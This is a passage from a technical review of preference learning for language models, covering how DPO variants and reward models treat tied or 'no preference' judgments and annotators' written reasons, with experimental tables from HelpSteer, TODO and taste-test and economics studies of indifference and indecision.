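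The second treatment counts a tie as half a vote for each option. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 for pairs of clips that people called equally good. They ignored pairs that people said they couldn't compare, which makes sense because that answer may contain no information about the rewards. A single "tie" button records both answers the same way.

The third treatment gives a tie its own probability. The threshold rule from the robot studies, known as the Rao-Kupper model, does this by assuming that people can't perceive small differences. Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970:

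P(person picks A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B) + 2ν × e^((R(A) + R(B))/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × e^((R(A) + R(B))/2) / (the same denominator)

In Davidson's model, the number ν (nu) sets how common ties are. Davidson wanted the odds between A and B to stay the same whether or not people may answer "tie", which the Rao-Kupper model does not ensure. Chen and colleagues set ν to 1 and the Rao-Kupper indifference threshold to about 1.1, so that in both models equally good replies tie half the time.

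| A's lead in reward | Rao-Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

The right way to handle ties depends on how people decide to report them. Suppose many people judge the same two replies, and reply A's true lead is 2. If they follow the Rao-Kupper model, A wins 94% of the votes that aren't ties, so a learner that discards ties overestimates the lead at 2.8. Counting each tie as half a vote for each reply underestimates it at 1.6. If people follow Davidson's model instead, discarding ties gives the correct lead of 2, and counting half votes gives 1.

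### What DPO does with a tied pair

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry rule in DPO with each of these two models. For a pair with a winner, all three versions train the language model to widen the winner's lead. For a tied pair, the two new versions train it to shrink the lead to zero, whichever reply is ahead. Ordinary DPO can't do this because it requires a winner for every pair.

The table shows how strongly a tied pair affects A's lead. The effect is positive if the pair widens the lead and negative if it narrows it. In the first column of results, A is labeled the winner although the replies are equally good.

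| A's current lead | Ordinary DPO, A named as winner | Half votes | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.23 |

Ordinary DPO moves a perfectly balanced pair out of balance and never moves it back. The other methods leave a balanced pair unchanged and correct an unbalanced one, and they differ only in how strongly they correct it.

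With ν at 1, the Davidson version is a form of half voting. It gives the same probabilities as asking a Bradley-Terry judge twice, with the reward difference halved, and recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree. For a pair with a winner, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is therefore exactly twice the half-vote loss at half the value of k. For a tie, the loss is lower than this doubled value by a constant, which does not affect what the model learns. Chen and colleagues did not test half votes separately, but their Davidson results show how half votes would perform.

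### Translation and summarization

The 2024 experiments used ties built from scores, not ties that people reported. For Chinese-to-English translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

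For summarization, Chen and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO on a dataset in which every pair already had a winner. For each prompt, they then relabelled as a tie the pair whose two summaries this model scored most similarly. To check these ties, they swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained with ordinary DPO again. Another model rated the resulting summaries better than human-written ones 60.9% of the time, up from 58.6% before the swap, so the original winners in these pairs seem to have carried little information.

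The next table gives each method's best result over a range of values of k, with the drift at that setting. When several settings tied for the best score, it shows the one with the least drift.

| Training | Translation score | Drift | Summaries judged better than human ones | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
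| Ordinary DPO, tied pairs given a winner | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

The translation column leaves out one run of ordinary DPO on clear pairs, with k at 0.1. That run got the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, by producing translations three times as long as the references. Its score on BLEU, an older measure that counts matching words, was much lower than that of the model before DPO.

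Giving tied pairs a winner lowered the translation score by half a point, about a tenth of what DPO had gained. Modelling the ties avoided this loss. The model then reached the same score as with clear pairs alone, and in the Rao-Kupper version it drifted less than half as far. But adding ties did not raise the best score. The runs on clear pairs stopped at a k of 1.55, where the score was still at its peak, so a higher k might have reduced their drift further.

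The summarization results are less certain, because each percentage is based on 256 summaries and has a margin of error of about six points. At similar drift, between 10 and 12, the Rao-Kupper version scored 68.0% and ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs scored 63.7%. The difference favours modelling ties but could be due to chance.

A third experiment, on translation from French with about 800 pairs of each kind, showed almost no benefit. Ordinary DPO scored 76.5 when trained on clear pairs and 76.4 with ties given a winner, while both tie versions scored 76.6. The Rao-Kupper version drifted slightly further than ordinary DPO on clear pairs. Its translations were 20% longer than the reference translations, and 57% longer when k was raised to 1.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that ties can help prevent the overlong translations that BLEURT fails to penalise, but they did not do so reliably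 in this experiment.

### Why ties keep the model close to its starting point

In DPO, a reply's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it. Two replies with equal rewards must therefore have become more or less likely by the same factor. For an ideally trained model:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/k)

Here p is the probability that people prefer A. Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to write A as B, and k is 0.5. If 80% of people prefer A, the ideal odds rise from 3:1 to 48:1. If people are evenly split, p is 0.5, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at 3:1. For tied replies, DPO's ideal odds are therefore the starting model's odds, which need not be 1:1.

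This also explains why drift in translation fell even when ordinary DPO treated ties as wins. If the winners assigned to tied pairs are close to arbitrary, they push the model in opposite directions across many similar pairs, and their effects partly cancel out. But the model still learns something arbitrary from each pair. On new tied pairs, the typical spread in the reward difference would ideally be zero. With k at 0.1, it was 13.2 after training on clear pairs only, 4.8 with ties given a winner, and 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper version.

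A model trained only on clear pairs is overconfident about close ones. Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper formula to classify new translation pairs, half of them clear and half tied. The model trained on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The Rao-Kupper version recognised 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

The version that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 adds experiments in which the tie versions did better than ordinary DPO. Again, no person reported the ties. In translation, a tie was now a pair that quality measures ranked differently. This is closer to "incomparable" than to "equal", since one translation may be more accurate and the other more fluent. In mathematics, a tie was a random pair of solutions to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts. In slides on the work, Chen attributes the improvement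 in mathematics to the model staying correct more often. This fits the theory, because a tie that discourages change could protect the model's ability to solve problems it already solves.

### Ties that people reported

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of tie in *TODO*. Their method, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO), uses the same Rao-Kupper formula with a smaller threshold, normally 0.5.

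Their main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored by GPT-4, and counted pairs with identical scores as ties. Each training set had 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. Ties therefore replaced clear pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues added ties to the clear pairs in their translation experiments. Replacement is a harder test, because a tie has to be as useful for training as the clear pair it replaces. Developers who have already collected ties only have to decide whether to add them to their clear pairs.

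On MT Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to open questions out of ten, TODO beat ordinary DPO in seven of eight comparisons. Much of this advantage did not come from ties. With Mistral-7B as the starting model and no ties in the data, TODO scored 6.74 and ordinary DPO scored 6.46. Even without ties, TODO's formula pushes the model harder to widen the winning answer's lead than ordinary DPO does, and this seems to have helped. Adding ties steadily lowered Mistral's score, to 6.24 when they made up 30% of the data. With Llama 3-8B, TODO did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91 compared with 6.74 without any.

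A smaller experiment used votes, most or all from chatbot contests, in which people had reported the ties themselves. Guo and colleagues compared training on 20,000 pairs without ties with training on 20,000 pairs of which 17% were ties. The table shows how accurately the trained model predicted preferences on 1,500 test pairs.

| Method | No ties | 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
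| TODO, threshold 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, threshold 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, threshold 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, threshold 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

People's ties helped at the three lower thresholds and hurt at the highest. The largest gain was 1.7 points, or 25 of the 1,500 test pairs, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. The paper gives its threshold setting as 0.5, where the gain was a third of a point, but its main comparison uses the result for a threshold of 0.1.

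A threshold of 0.1 is also an implausible description of how people judge replies. It implies that two equally good replies would tie only 5% of the time, but Guo and colleagues found that 29% of the votes in one Chatbot Arena collection were ties. As the threshold approaches zero, the formula turns into ordinary DPO with half votes, except that each tie counts double. The best result with ties marked by people therefore came from a method very close to the one from 2017. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared their methods with plain half votes, so their experiments are stronger evidence for removing false winners than for giving ties a separate probability.

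### When a half vote is correct

Liu and colleagues give a condition under which half votes, and finer grades too, teach the reward model the right thing. They turn each answer into a number Z. With three answers, Z is 1 if the person prefers A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the person prefers B. The condition is that the average answer matches the share of the population that prefers A:

average of Z = P(A is better than B)

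Suppose 80% of people prefer A. The condition holds if 60% of annotators answer "A" and 40% answer "tie", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training then uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without a threshold, and counts each answer as Z of a vote for A and 1 − Z of a vote for B, where Z is 1 for "A" and 0.5 for "tie".

Liu and colleagues call the condition "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses varied widely, but their average was one pound off. Liu and colleagues also suggest telling annotators what each grade means, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that reply.

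In theory, graded answers help by lowering Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise in its training data. They lower it because they are less noisy than forced choices. In the example, forced choices would be 1 for 80% of people and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. The three-answer version has the same average but a variance of 0.06.

The condition is demanding, though, because it requires that people who answer "tie" would split evenly if they had to choose. Under the Rao-Kupper model they would not, because some of them lean towards A too weakly to report it. When A leads by 2, for example, A would get 88% of the votes in a forced choice, but only 83% when ties are allowed and counted as half a vote each. Testing the condition would require asking the same people in both formats.

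Liu and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they trained reward models on forced choices, three-level answers, five-level answers and the exact probability that people prefer A. Reward models trained on finer answers were more accurate, both on data like the training data and on different data. No annotator knows the exact probability, so the labels probably came from a scoring model. In the second experiment, they kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied how many were ties. A certain proportion of ties improved the reward model, so ties again helped more than the clear pairs they replaced. In Guo and colleagues' UltraFeedback data, by contrast, replacing 20% of the clear pairs with ties slightly lowered TODO's accuracy, from 77.3% to 76.9%.

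*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits the thresholds between grades to the data, instead of setting them by hand or assuming that "slightly better" means 75%. With only the answers "A", "tie" and "B", and thresholds at equal distances from zero, this would be the Rao-Kupper model. The fitted model predicted the grade of new answers to within one level about 85% of the time. This measure is lenient, because always predicting the middle grade on a five-level scale would be within one level for three of the five grades.

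### Does a draw mean equal quality?

All these methods assume that a tie is evidence that two replies are about equally good. In chatbot contests, where people report the ties, the rating systems make the stronger assumption that a tie is evidence that the two language models are about equally good. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together.

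In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on about 160,000 contests, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They took the contests in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions for all four rating systems, by 0.5% to 3% on average relative to the original accuracy, even though the results to predict still included draws. With the Bradley-Terry system and contests between search assistants, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

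Draws also had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. They were only slightly less common in the tenth of contests with the largest rating gaps. The kind of question mattered more. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because both models tend to give the same correct answer to such questions.

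This is a good reason to ignore draws when ranking models, but not necessarily a reason to ignore them in training. A contest rating combines a model's performance on all questions into one number, so a draw on an easy question wrongly moves the ratings of a strong and a weak model closer together. A reward model scores each reply to its own prompt, and two replies to an easy question may deserve the same score. The results do suggest that a training set with many ties judged by people will contain many easy questions, which teach the learner little about hard ones.

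Even on an easy question, a tie can be ambiguous. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a Chatbot Arena user asked for the height of Mount Everest. One model gave the height in a single sentence, while the other added a paragraph about the mountain's location, name and popularity with climbers. The user saw no obvious difference. Giving both replies the same reward implies that the extra paragraph had no value to this user, who may only have meant that both answers were correct.

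## Written reasons in the training of language models

A sentence of explanation could have shown what the Chatbot Arena user meant by calling the two answers about Mount Everest a tie. Some developers ask annotators for such sentences to check that people are judging carefully, to train a model that writes critiques, or to find out which feature decided a choice. It also matters who wrote the reason. In some of this research, a language model wrote it after seeing which reply had won.

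### What the HelpSteer annotators did

The main public collection of human reasons is HelpSteer, a series of datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two replies to the same prompt on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators then said which reply was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in a text box. They could mark both replies as invalid but could not rate them as equal, because the researchers wanted them to choose between the replies and look closely at small differences.

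When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. This seems to support forcing a choice. But the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter reply when they thought the two were tied, which would also produce consistent choices. A learner trained only on the choices can't distinguish this rule from a real preference for brevity. Some annotators still wrote that the replies were equal.

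Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar scores. They discarded pairs in which those three scores spanned more than two points, about a tenth of the total. For example, a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first reply, would be discarded because the closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The researchers also left out the 22% with an average that rounded to zero, such as a pair scored −1, −1 and 1, and kept 7,118 pairs.

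This filtering raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the increase is automatic, because the filter removes disagreement whether the outlier was careless or noticed something the others missed.

The dataset contains 24,698 reasons, averaging 483 characters, or about four sentences. The researchers dropped another 7.6% that didn't indicate which reply was better, because a language model asked to repair them might have made things up.

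Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave stricter instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Reasons had to be 10 to 50 words long and open with a set phrase, such as "Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2". The guidelines banned vague statements and text copied from an AI. More than 6,400 people, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English, judged 40,476 pairs. The average reason was 215 characters long.

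### What the reasons revealed about the data

Having to give a reason may make people choose more carefully, but everyone in both projects had to give one, so there is no comparison group. The outlier filter used only the scores. The researchers mainly used the written reasons afterwards, to see what people had paid attention to.

A language model sorted the 2024 reasons by topic. It classed 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and only 5.9% style, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance. But the guidelines also listed the criteria in order of priority, so the annotators may partly have been repeating the guidelines.

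Keyword counts are harder to trust. The 2024 paper found words about correctness in 12.9% of the reasons. The 2025 paper reports 67.7% for the same dataset and word list, and does not explain the difference.

The reasons were more useful for interpreting an odd result from 2025. A reward model trained only on the programming pairs chose the correct solution in 54.8% of the coding problems on JudgeBench, a test for models that judge replies. One trained only on science pairs scored 66.7%, a difference of just five problems out of 42. Wang and colleagues suggest that their programming annotators also favored helpful comments and good coding style, while the test measures only correctness. The reasons fit this explanation, because 38.0% of those for programming mentioned length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts.

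### Training on people's reasons

The 2024 study also tested whether training on reasons works better than training on choices. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to read two replies, write a reason and then name the better reply. They trained another version to name the better reply without writing a reason. They tested both on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of replies with a known better reply. Chat-Hard, one of its four categories, includes pairs made up of a good reply and a great one.

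| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat-Hard | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| The choice only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A reason, then the choice | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |

Reasons lowered the overall score by 1.9 points. Most of the loss was in maths and coding, where the model did slightly worse than before training. On Chat-Hard, the category closest to the training data, reasons raised the score by 2.2 points. The researchers tried several settings for each method and reported its best score on RewardBench, so small differences may mean little.

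Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can infer why a reply is better more effectively on its own than by learning from people's explanations. The training method may also partly explain the result, because it rewards the model for predicting every word of the text. With a reason of around 100 words, the choice makes up only a small part of what the model learns. The researchers caution that a larger dataset or more structured reasons could change the result.

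Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, which score each reply separately and don't use the written reasons, did better than both versions. The basic model scored 91.5 overall, and the best, which also used the helpfulness ratings and the strength of each preference, scored 94.1.

The 2025 reward models also learned only from choices, and the one trained on the English pairs picked up length as a misleading cue. It preferred the correct reply to the incorrect one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but 59.8% of the time when the incorrect reply was longer. Reasons might help to correct such a bias, but the 2025 study did not test this.

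That study also trained models that write a critique before scoring a reply. The best of these scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, compared with 82.4% for the best Bradley-Terry model. But the models wrote the critiques themselves, and the two methods started from different language models, so the result provides little evidence about the value of people's reasons.

### Feedback that leads to a better reply

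A critique can also help improve a reply. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 7,000 annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful a reply was, and other people used this feedback to edit replies. The researchers then trained one model to write feedback and another to make the edits.

With both models, an NVIDIA language model scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test in which another model judges answers to difficult questions. It had scored 85.0 in 2024 without them. The improved system also generated many drafts, critiques and edits for each question, so the gain did not come from the human feedback alone. The annotators explained their view of a single reply rather than a choice between two. Such feedback can be valuable even if it does not help a reward model predict choices.

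### Reasons written by a machine

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, reported much larger gains from reasons, but no person wrote them. The researchers took existing pairs, told a language model which reply had won and asked it to explain why. They then added the explanation to the DPO loss:

loss = −ln P(the winner beats the loser) − γ × ln P(reason)

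The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second trains the model to write the reason. The number γ (gamma), usually 2, sets how much the reason counts.

On the Orca dataset, the researchers compared each model's replies with those of a model trained only to imitate the preferred replies. The model trained with ordinary DPO won about 60% of the comparisons after training on 9,000 pairs. A model also trained on written reasons matched that with only 3,000 pairs, and won over 66% with more pairs.

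Part of this gain may come from shorter replies. GPT-4o, the judge, was asked to pick the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" reply. Concision was often among the reasons, and replies averaged 364 characters after training with reasons and 2,021 after training without them. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because reasons also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which can correct for length, and slightly improved accuracy on factual questions. With another starting model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, detailed reasons made no clear difference, while more general ones helped a little.

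Just and colleagues also tested bad reasons. A model trained on reasons shuffled between pairs won less than 1% of contests against one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. The content of a reason matters, but the shuffled reasons may have just taught the model to write irrelevant text.

None of this shows that asking people why they chose is worthwhile. In the earlier example where trajectory A was better on both speed and distance, only the passenger's reason distinguished the hurried passenger from the cautious one. A language model that knew only the two trajectories and the choice would write "speed" equally often for both, so its reasons would not tell them apart. The model can add general knowledge of what makes an option good, but no new information about the person who chose.

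The theory from Just and colleagues has the same limitation. Their proof that reasons reduce the amount of data needed assumes a small H(reason | choice), which is the uncertainty about the reason, in bits, that remains once the choice is known. The proof therefore covers reasons that are easy to guess from the choice, but a person's answer is most informative when it is hard to guess.

### Rewarding a model for finding people's reasons

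In 2026, several projects returned to human reasons, but without training models to copy their wording. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turns the HelpSteer3 reasons into checklists. The model writes its own analysis of two replies, and training rewards it for covering the checklist's points as well as for choosing correctly. This consistently beat rewarding the choice alone, with large gains on programming, where the 2024 method had done badly. When training rewarded only the analysis, the model's choices stopped matching that analysis.

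*RightDiff* (2026) reports that when training rewarded only correct choices, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but the model found noticeably fewer of the reasons people agreed on. It more often made the right choice for the wrong reason, much like the robot reward models that predicted preferences well by relying on a misleading cue. The *RightDiff* method gives credit for a correct choice only if the model also finds the differences that mattered. Of the methods compared, it had the highest accuracy and found the most human reasons. However, another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, prepared the reference list from the human data, so the test does not purely compare the model's reasons with people's own words.

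These results are better evidence for human reasons than those of Just and colleagues, because people wrote the original text. They do not necessarily conflict with the 2024 result, since a model may learn little from imitating an explanation but benefit from having its own analysis checked against one. But this check can be unreliable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards critiques for resembling human ones, and this signal is right 85.71% of the time. The paper attributes weaker results and unstable training to the errors, and does not settle whether human critiques are necessary.

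Other projects use reasons as evidence about what mattered to people. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) has a language model turn people's justifications into general principles. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators choose between two replies and describe any sensitive information each one leaked and anything relevant it left out. These descriptions show the learner which detail was the problem, which a choice alone does not.

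### The cost of a written reason

Just and colleagues say that human reasons are costly, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* says that good critiques are difficult and resource-intensive to collect, but neither gives a figure. The HelpSteer papers describe annotators' pay only in general terms and do not say how long annotators took to write a reason.

At 40 words a minute, counting five characters as a word, an annotator would have needed about 2.4 minutes to type an average reason in the 2024 project and just over one minute in the 2025 project. Typing all 24,698 reasons from 2024 would have taken about 1,000 hours. Reading the conversation and both replies at 240 words a minute would have taken about three minutes per pair in 2024 and five in 2025. If annotators did nothing but read and type, writing reasons would have reduced the number of pairs they could judge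 per hour by roughly 44% in 2024 and 18% in 2025. The real reductions were probably smaller, because annotators also rated the replies and checked facts.

Collecting reasons for only some of the pairs can save time. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts criteria from human critiques, applies them to pairs for which people gave only a choice, and reports consistent improvements on seven tests of reward models. This resembles the robot experiment in which reasons for a quarter of the pairs provided most of the benefit.

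Models that write reasons also need more computing power. In 2024, training one took four times as much computation as training a Bradley-Terry model. In 2025, scoring a single reply took more than 100 times as much. Wang and colleagues considered this much less practical for training a language model, which requires the reward model to score a very large number of replies.

Researchers could test whether people's reasons are worth the time by paying two groups of annotators for the same number of hours. One group would only choose between answers, and so would judge more pairs, while the other would also explain its choices. A language model could then write reasons for the first group's choices, to show how much of any benefit depends on getting the reasons from people.

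## What people mean when they report no preference

Learners that use equal answers mostly assume that people give them when two options have similar rewards. Taste researchers can check part of this assumption with a placebo pair, which is two samples of the same product. They ask people which sample they prefer and allow "no preference" as an answer. People should choose that answer because the samples are identical.

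### Preferences between identical samples

Most people don't report "no preference", even when the samples are identical. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers placebo pairs, which consist of two identical samples. When people compared potato chips and answered in writing, only about 30% chose "no preference", wherever that option appeared on the answer sheet. Korean consumers chose it even less often.

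Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, found a similar difference between countries with grapefruit juice. When the two samples were identical, 96 American participants answered "no preference" 24% of the time and 192 Japanese participants did so 9% of the time. The researchers found no clear sign that participants tended to pick the first sample or the one with the higher code number.

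A few of these preferences may be real, since two chips from the same bag can differ in salt. But asking the question also implies that there is a difference. Taste researchers call this a hidden demand characteristic. It probably affects robot studies too, where a person who has just watched two videos may feel obliged to prefer one.

### Using identical pairs as a baseline

A 75% preference for one of two products doesn't show that 75% of people can taste a difference. To interpret that figure, researchers need to know how people would have answered if the products had been identical. Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony (2007), in *Be your own placebo*, proposed getting this baseline by having the same people compare a pair of identical products as well as a pair of different ones.

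Suppose 200 people would split 70, 60 and 70 on identical samples. The table compares this with two invented product tests.

| | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical samples | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| First product test | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Second product test | 85 | 30 | 85 |

A chi-squared test squares the difference between each count and its baseline, divides by the baseline and adds up the results. The first product test gives 400/70 + 100/60 + 100/70 = 8.8. Chance alone would produce a total above 6 less than 5% of the time, so people probably do prefer A. The second test gives 21.4, although A and B got the same number of votes. Far fewer people than expected answered "no preference", which suggests that some people really like A and others really like B, a split that comparing the votes for A and B would have missed.

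The baseline has to match the population being tested. If 200 Japanese participants tasted identical juices and 9% answered "no preference", comparing them with the American rate of 24% would give a chi-square statistic of 24.7, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the juices differed. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, add that one such test gives too many false alarms unless the baseline comes from a very large sample, because the test treats the baseline as exact.

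A robot could use identical pairs in the same way. They contain no information about the weights, but they do contain information about the indifference threshold, delta, because the difference in reward is known to be zero. If s is the share of equal answers a person gives to identical pairs, the threshold rule gives:

δ = ln((1 + s) / (1 − s))

A 30% share corresponds to a delta of 0.62, the American 24% to 0.49, and the Japanese 9% to 0.18. All three are well below the delta of 1 that Bıyık and colleagues assumed.

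### Films that people called equal

Taste tests show that people often report a preference when there is nothing to prefer. Film ratings suggest that people also call things equal when they value them differently. *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (Jones, Brun and Boyer, 2011) summarises several studies in which over 200 participants compared and rated films and television series. Participants' ratings agreed with their stated preferences 92.5% of the time, but when they called two films equal, they had given both the same rating only 42.7% of the time.

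The ratings may be part of the cause. Some participants needed only three levels to rank everything, and Jones and colleagues think that, on a five-point scale, such people give neighbouring scores to films they see as equivalent. Ratings were also less stable than comparisons over a fifteen-day break.

The equal answers also conflicted with one another. In one experiment, fewer than half the participants gave answers that formed a contradictory loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Most of the loops included at least one equal answer. A threshold for noticing differences would produce such loops. For example, someone who notices only differences above 0.5 and values three films at 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 would call the first and second equal, and the second and third equal, but prefer the third to the first. A learner that takes "equal" to mean exactly equal value can't fit all three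 answers.

### Four meanings of one button

Someone who presses "about equal" may mean any of four things, and a learner should draw a different conclusion from each.

| What the person means | What the learner should conclude |
|---|---|
| The options are equally good | The rewards match, so the answer gives an exact trade-off between features |
| I can't notice a difference | The rewards are probably close, but one option may be slightly better |
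| I can't rank them | The options have competing advantages, and the rewards need not be close |
| I don't want to think about it | Almost nothing about the options |

Philosophers use a small-improvement test to distinguish equally good options from options a person can't rank. Suppose a passenger calls a fast trip and a cautious trip about equal, and the car then offers a version of the fast trip that arrives two minutes sooner. If the original trips were equally good, the quicker version must be better than the cautious trip, and the passenger should pick it. A passenger who can't weigh speed against caution will probably still be unable to choose between it and the cautious trip, despite clearly preferring it to the original fast trip.

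A passenger who overlooks small differences could also keep answering "about equal" after the other trip is improved, if the cautious trip had been slightly better all along. The car can check by improving each trip separately, by an amount the passenger would notice on its own. A trip that was already ahead or level must win by a noticeable margin once it is improved. A passenger who answers "about equal" both times is therefore not applying a fixed threshold to a single score, unless one of the answers was a slip.

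The test can't distinguish a passenger who has no ranking from one who has a definite ranking but can't work it out. The two fast trips are easy to compare because they differ in one respect, but comparing a fast trip with a cautious one is hard, so a passenger may fail to work out a ranking they do have. The distinction matters less for a learner than for philosophers, because treating the rewards as equal would be wrong in either case.

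In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2021) offered people a choice between a fixed sum and a lottery with equal chances of paying $20 or nothing, and also let them leave the choice to chance. People typically left it to chance for every sum between $5.30 and $11.90. Someone who finds $6 exactly as good as the lottery must find $7 better, so exact equality can explain leaving the choice to chance at only one sum in that range. But some people may like to randomise, and the range alone doesn't distinguish them from people who couldn't decide.

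### Separate answers in an economic experiment

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices can reveal this kind of indecision if the researcher observes choices from more than one set of options. Economists used to assume that they could not. Suppose a person would accept either A or B, and the researcher adds a slightly better version of B. Someone who was indifferent between A and B will now want only the improved B, while someone who couldn't rank them will drop the old B but may still accept A.

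In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, Gerasimou (2021) collected choices of this kind from 282 people, starting in September 2019. Each person saw 50 menus of two to four options, and each option was a pair of £10 gift cards. People could tick as many options as they liked. At the end, the computer drew one of each person's menus for payment, and anyone who had ticked everything on it got one of its options at random. Ticking everything therefore did no harm if the options were equally good, but it risked a worse prize if they weren't.

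Half the participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now". If the computer drew that menu, they lost 30p of their £2.40 in cash and then had to choose. The table shows the answers to menus with two options.

| | Chose one | Chose both | Not choosing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could decline | 74.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| Had to choose | 83.8% | 16.2% | not offered |

A single "no preference" button would have combined two answers that people used about equally often. If the groups were otherwise alike, about three quarters of the people who would have declined picked one option when they could not decline, and the rest ticked both. Roughly one in six of the "both" answers in the group that could not decline would then have come from people who wanted to put off the choice.

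Gerasimou also tested which kind of preference best explained each person's 50 decisions. In the latest version of the analysis, a complete ranking, usually with ties, was the best fit for 33% of people, and preferences that leave some options unranked against each other were the best fit for 22%. Some people therefore have options they can't rank, even among gift cards for local shops and cafés. Neither kind of preference explained the other 45% of people's decisions well.

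### What the learner gets wrong

If a learner reads every equal answer as a small difference in reward, then calling trajectories A and B "about equal" in the first passenger example implies that two units of speed are worth one unit of distance. But if the passenger said this because they couldn't rank the two, the car might make A one unit faster and get the same answer. The learner would then infer that three units of speed are also worth one unit of distance. Both equations hold only if speed and distance are worth nothing, so the learner will conclude that the passenger hardly cares about either, when the choice is hard because the passenger cares so much about both.

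Boredom causes a different kind of error. In the same example, with a delta of 1, a hurried passenger should answer "about equal" 32% of the time and a cautious one 45%. One such answer has little effect. But if a hurried passenger loses interest and gives that answer for ten similar pairs, the learner lowers the probability that the passenger is hurried from 50% to 3%.

Data from people confirm that the simplest corrections fail. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. Among 60 people who had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. Another 62 people could also answer "flip a coin". In this group, the same patient's share was 89% when the researchers left out the coin flips, and 77% when they counted each one as half a vote for each patient.

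McElfresh and colleagues take this as evidence that indecision doesn't only mean the options are nearly equal. But the threshold rule predicts almost the same pattern, giving 91% and 79% with a delta of about 1, which matches the share of coin flips. Their second survey provides stronger evidence, since a rule based on small differences was the best fit for only 27% of the people who sometimes chose the coin.

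### Better buttons and better wording

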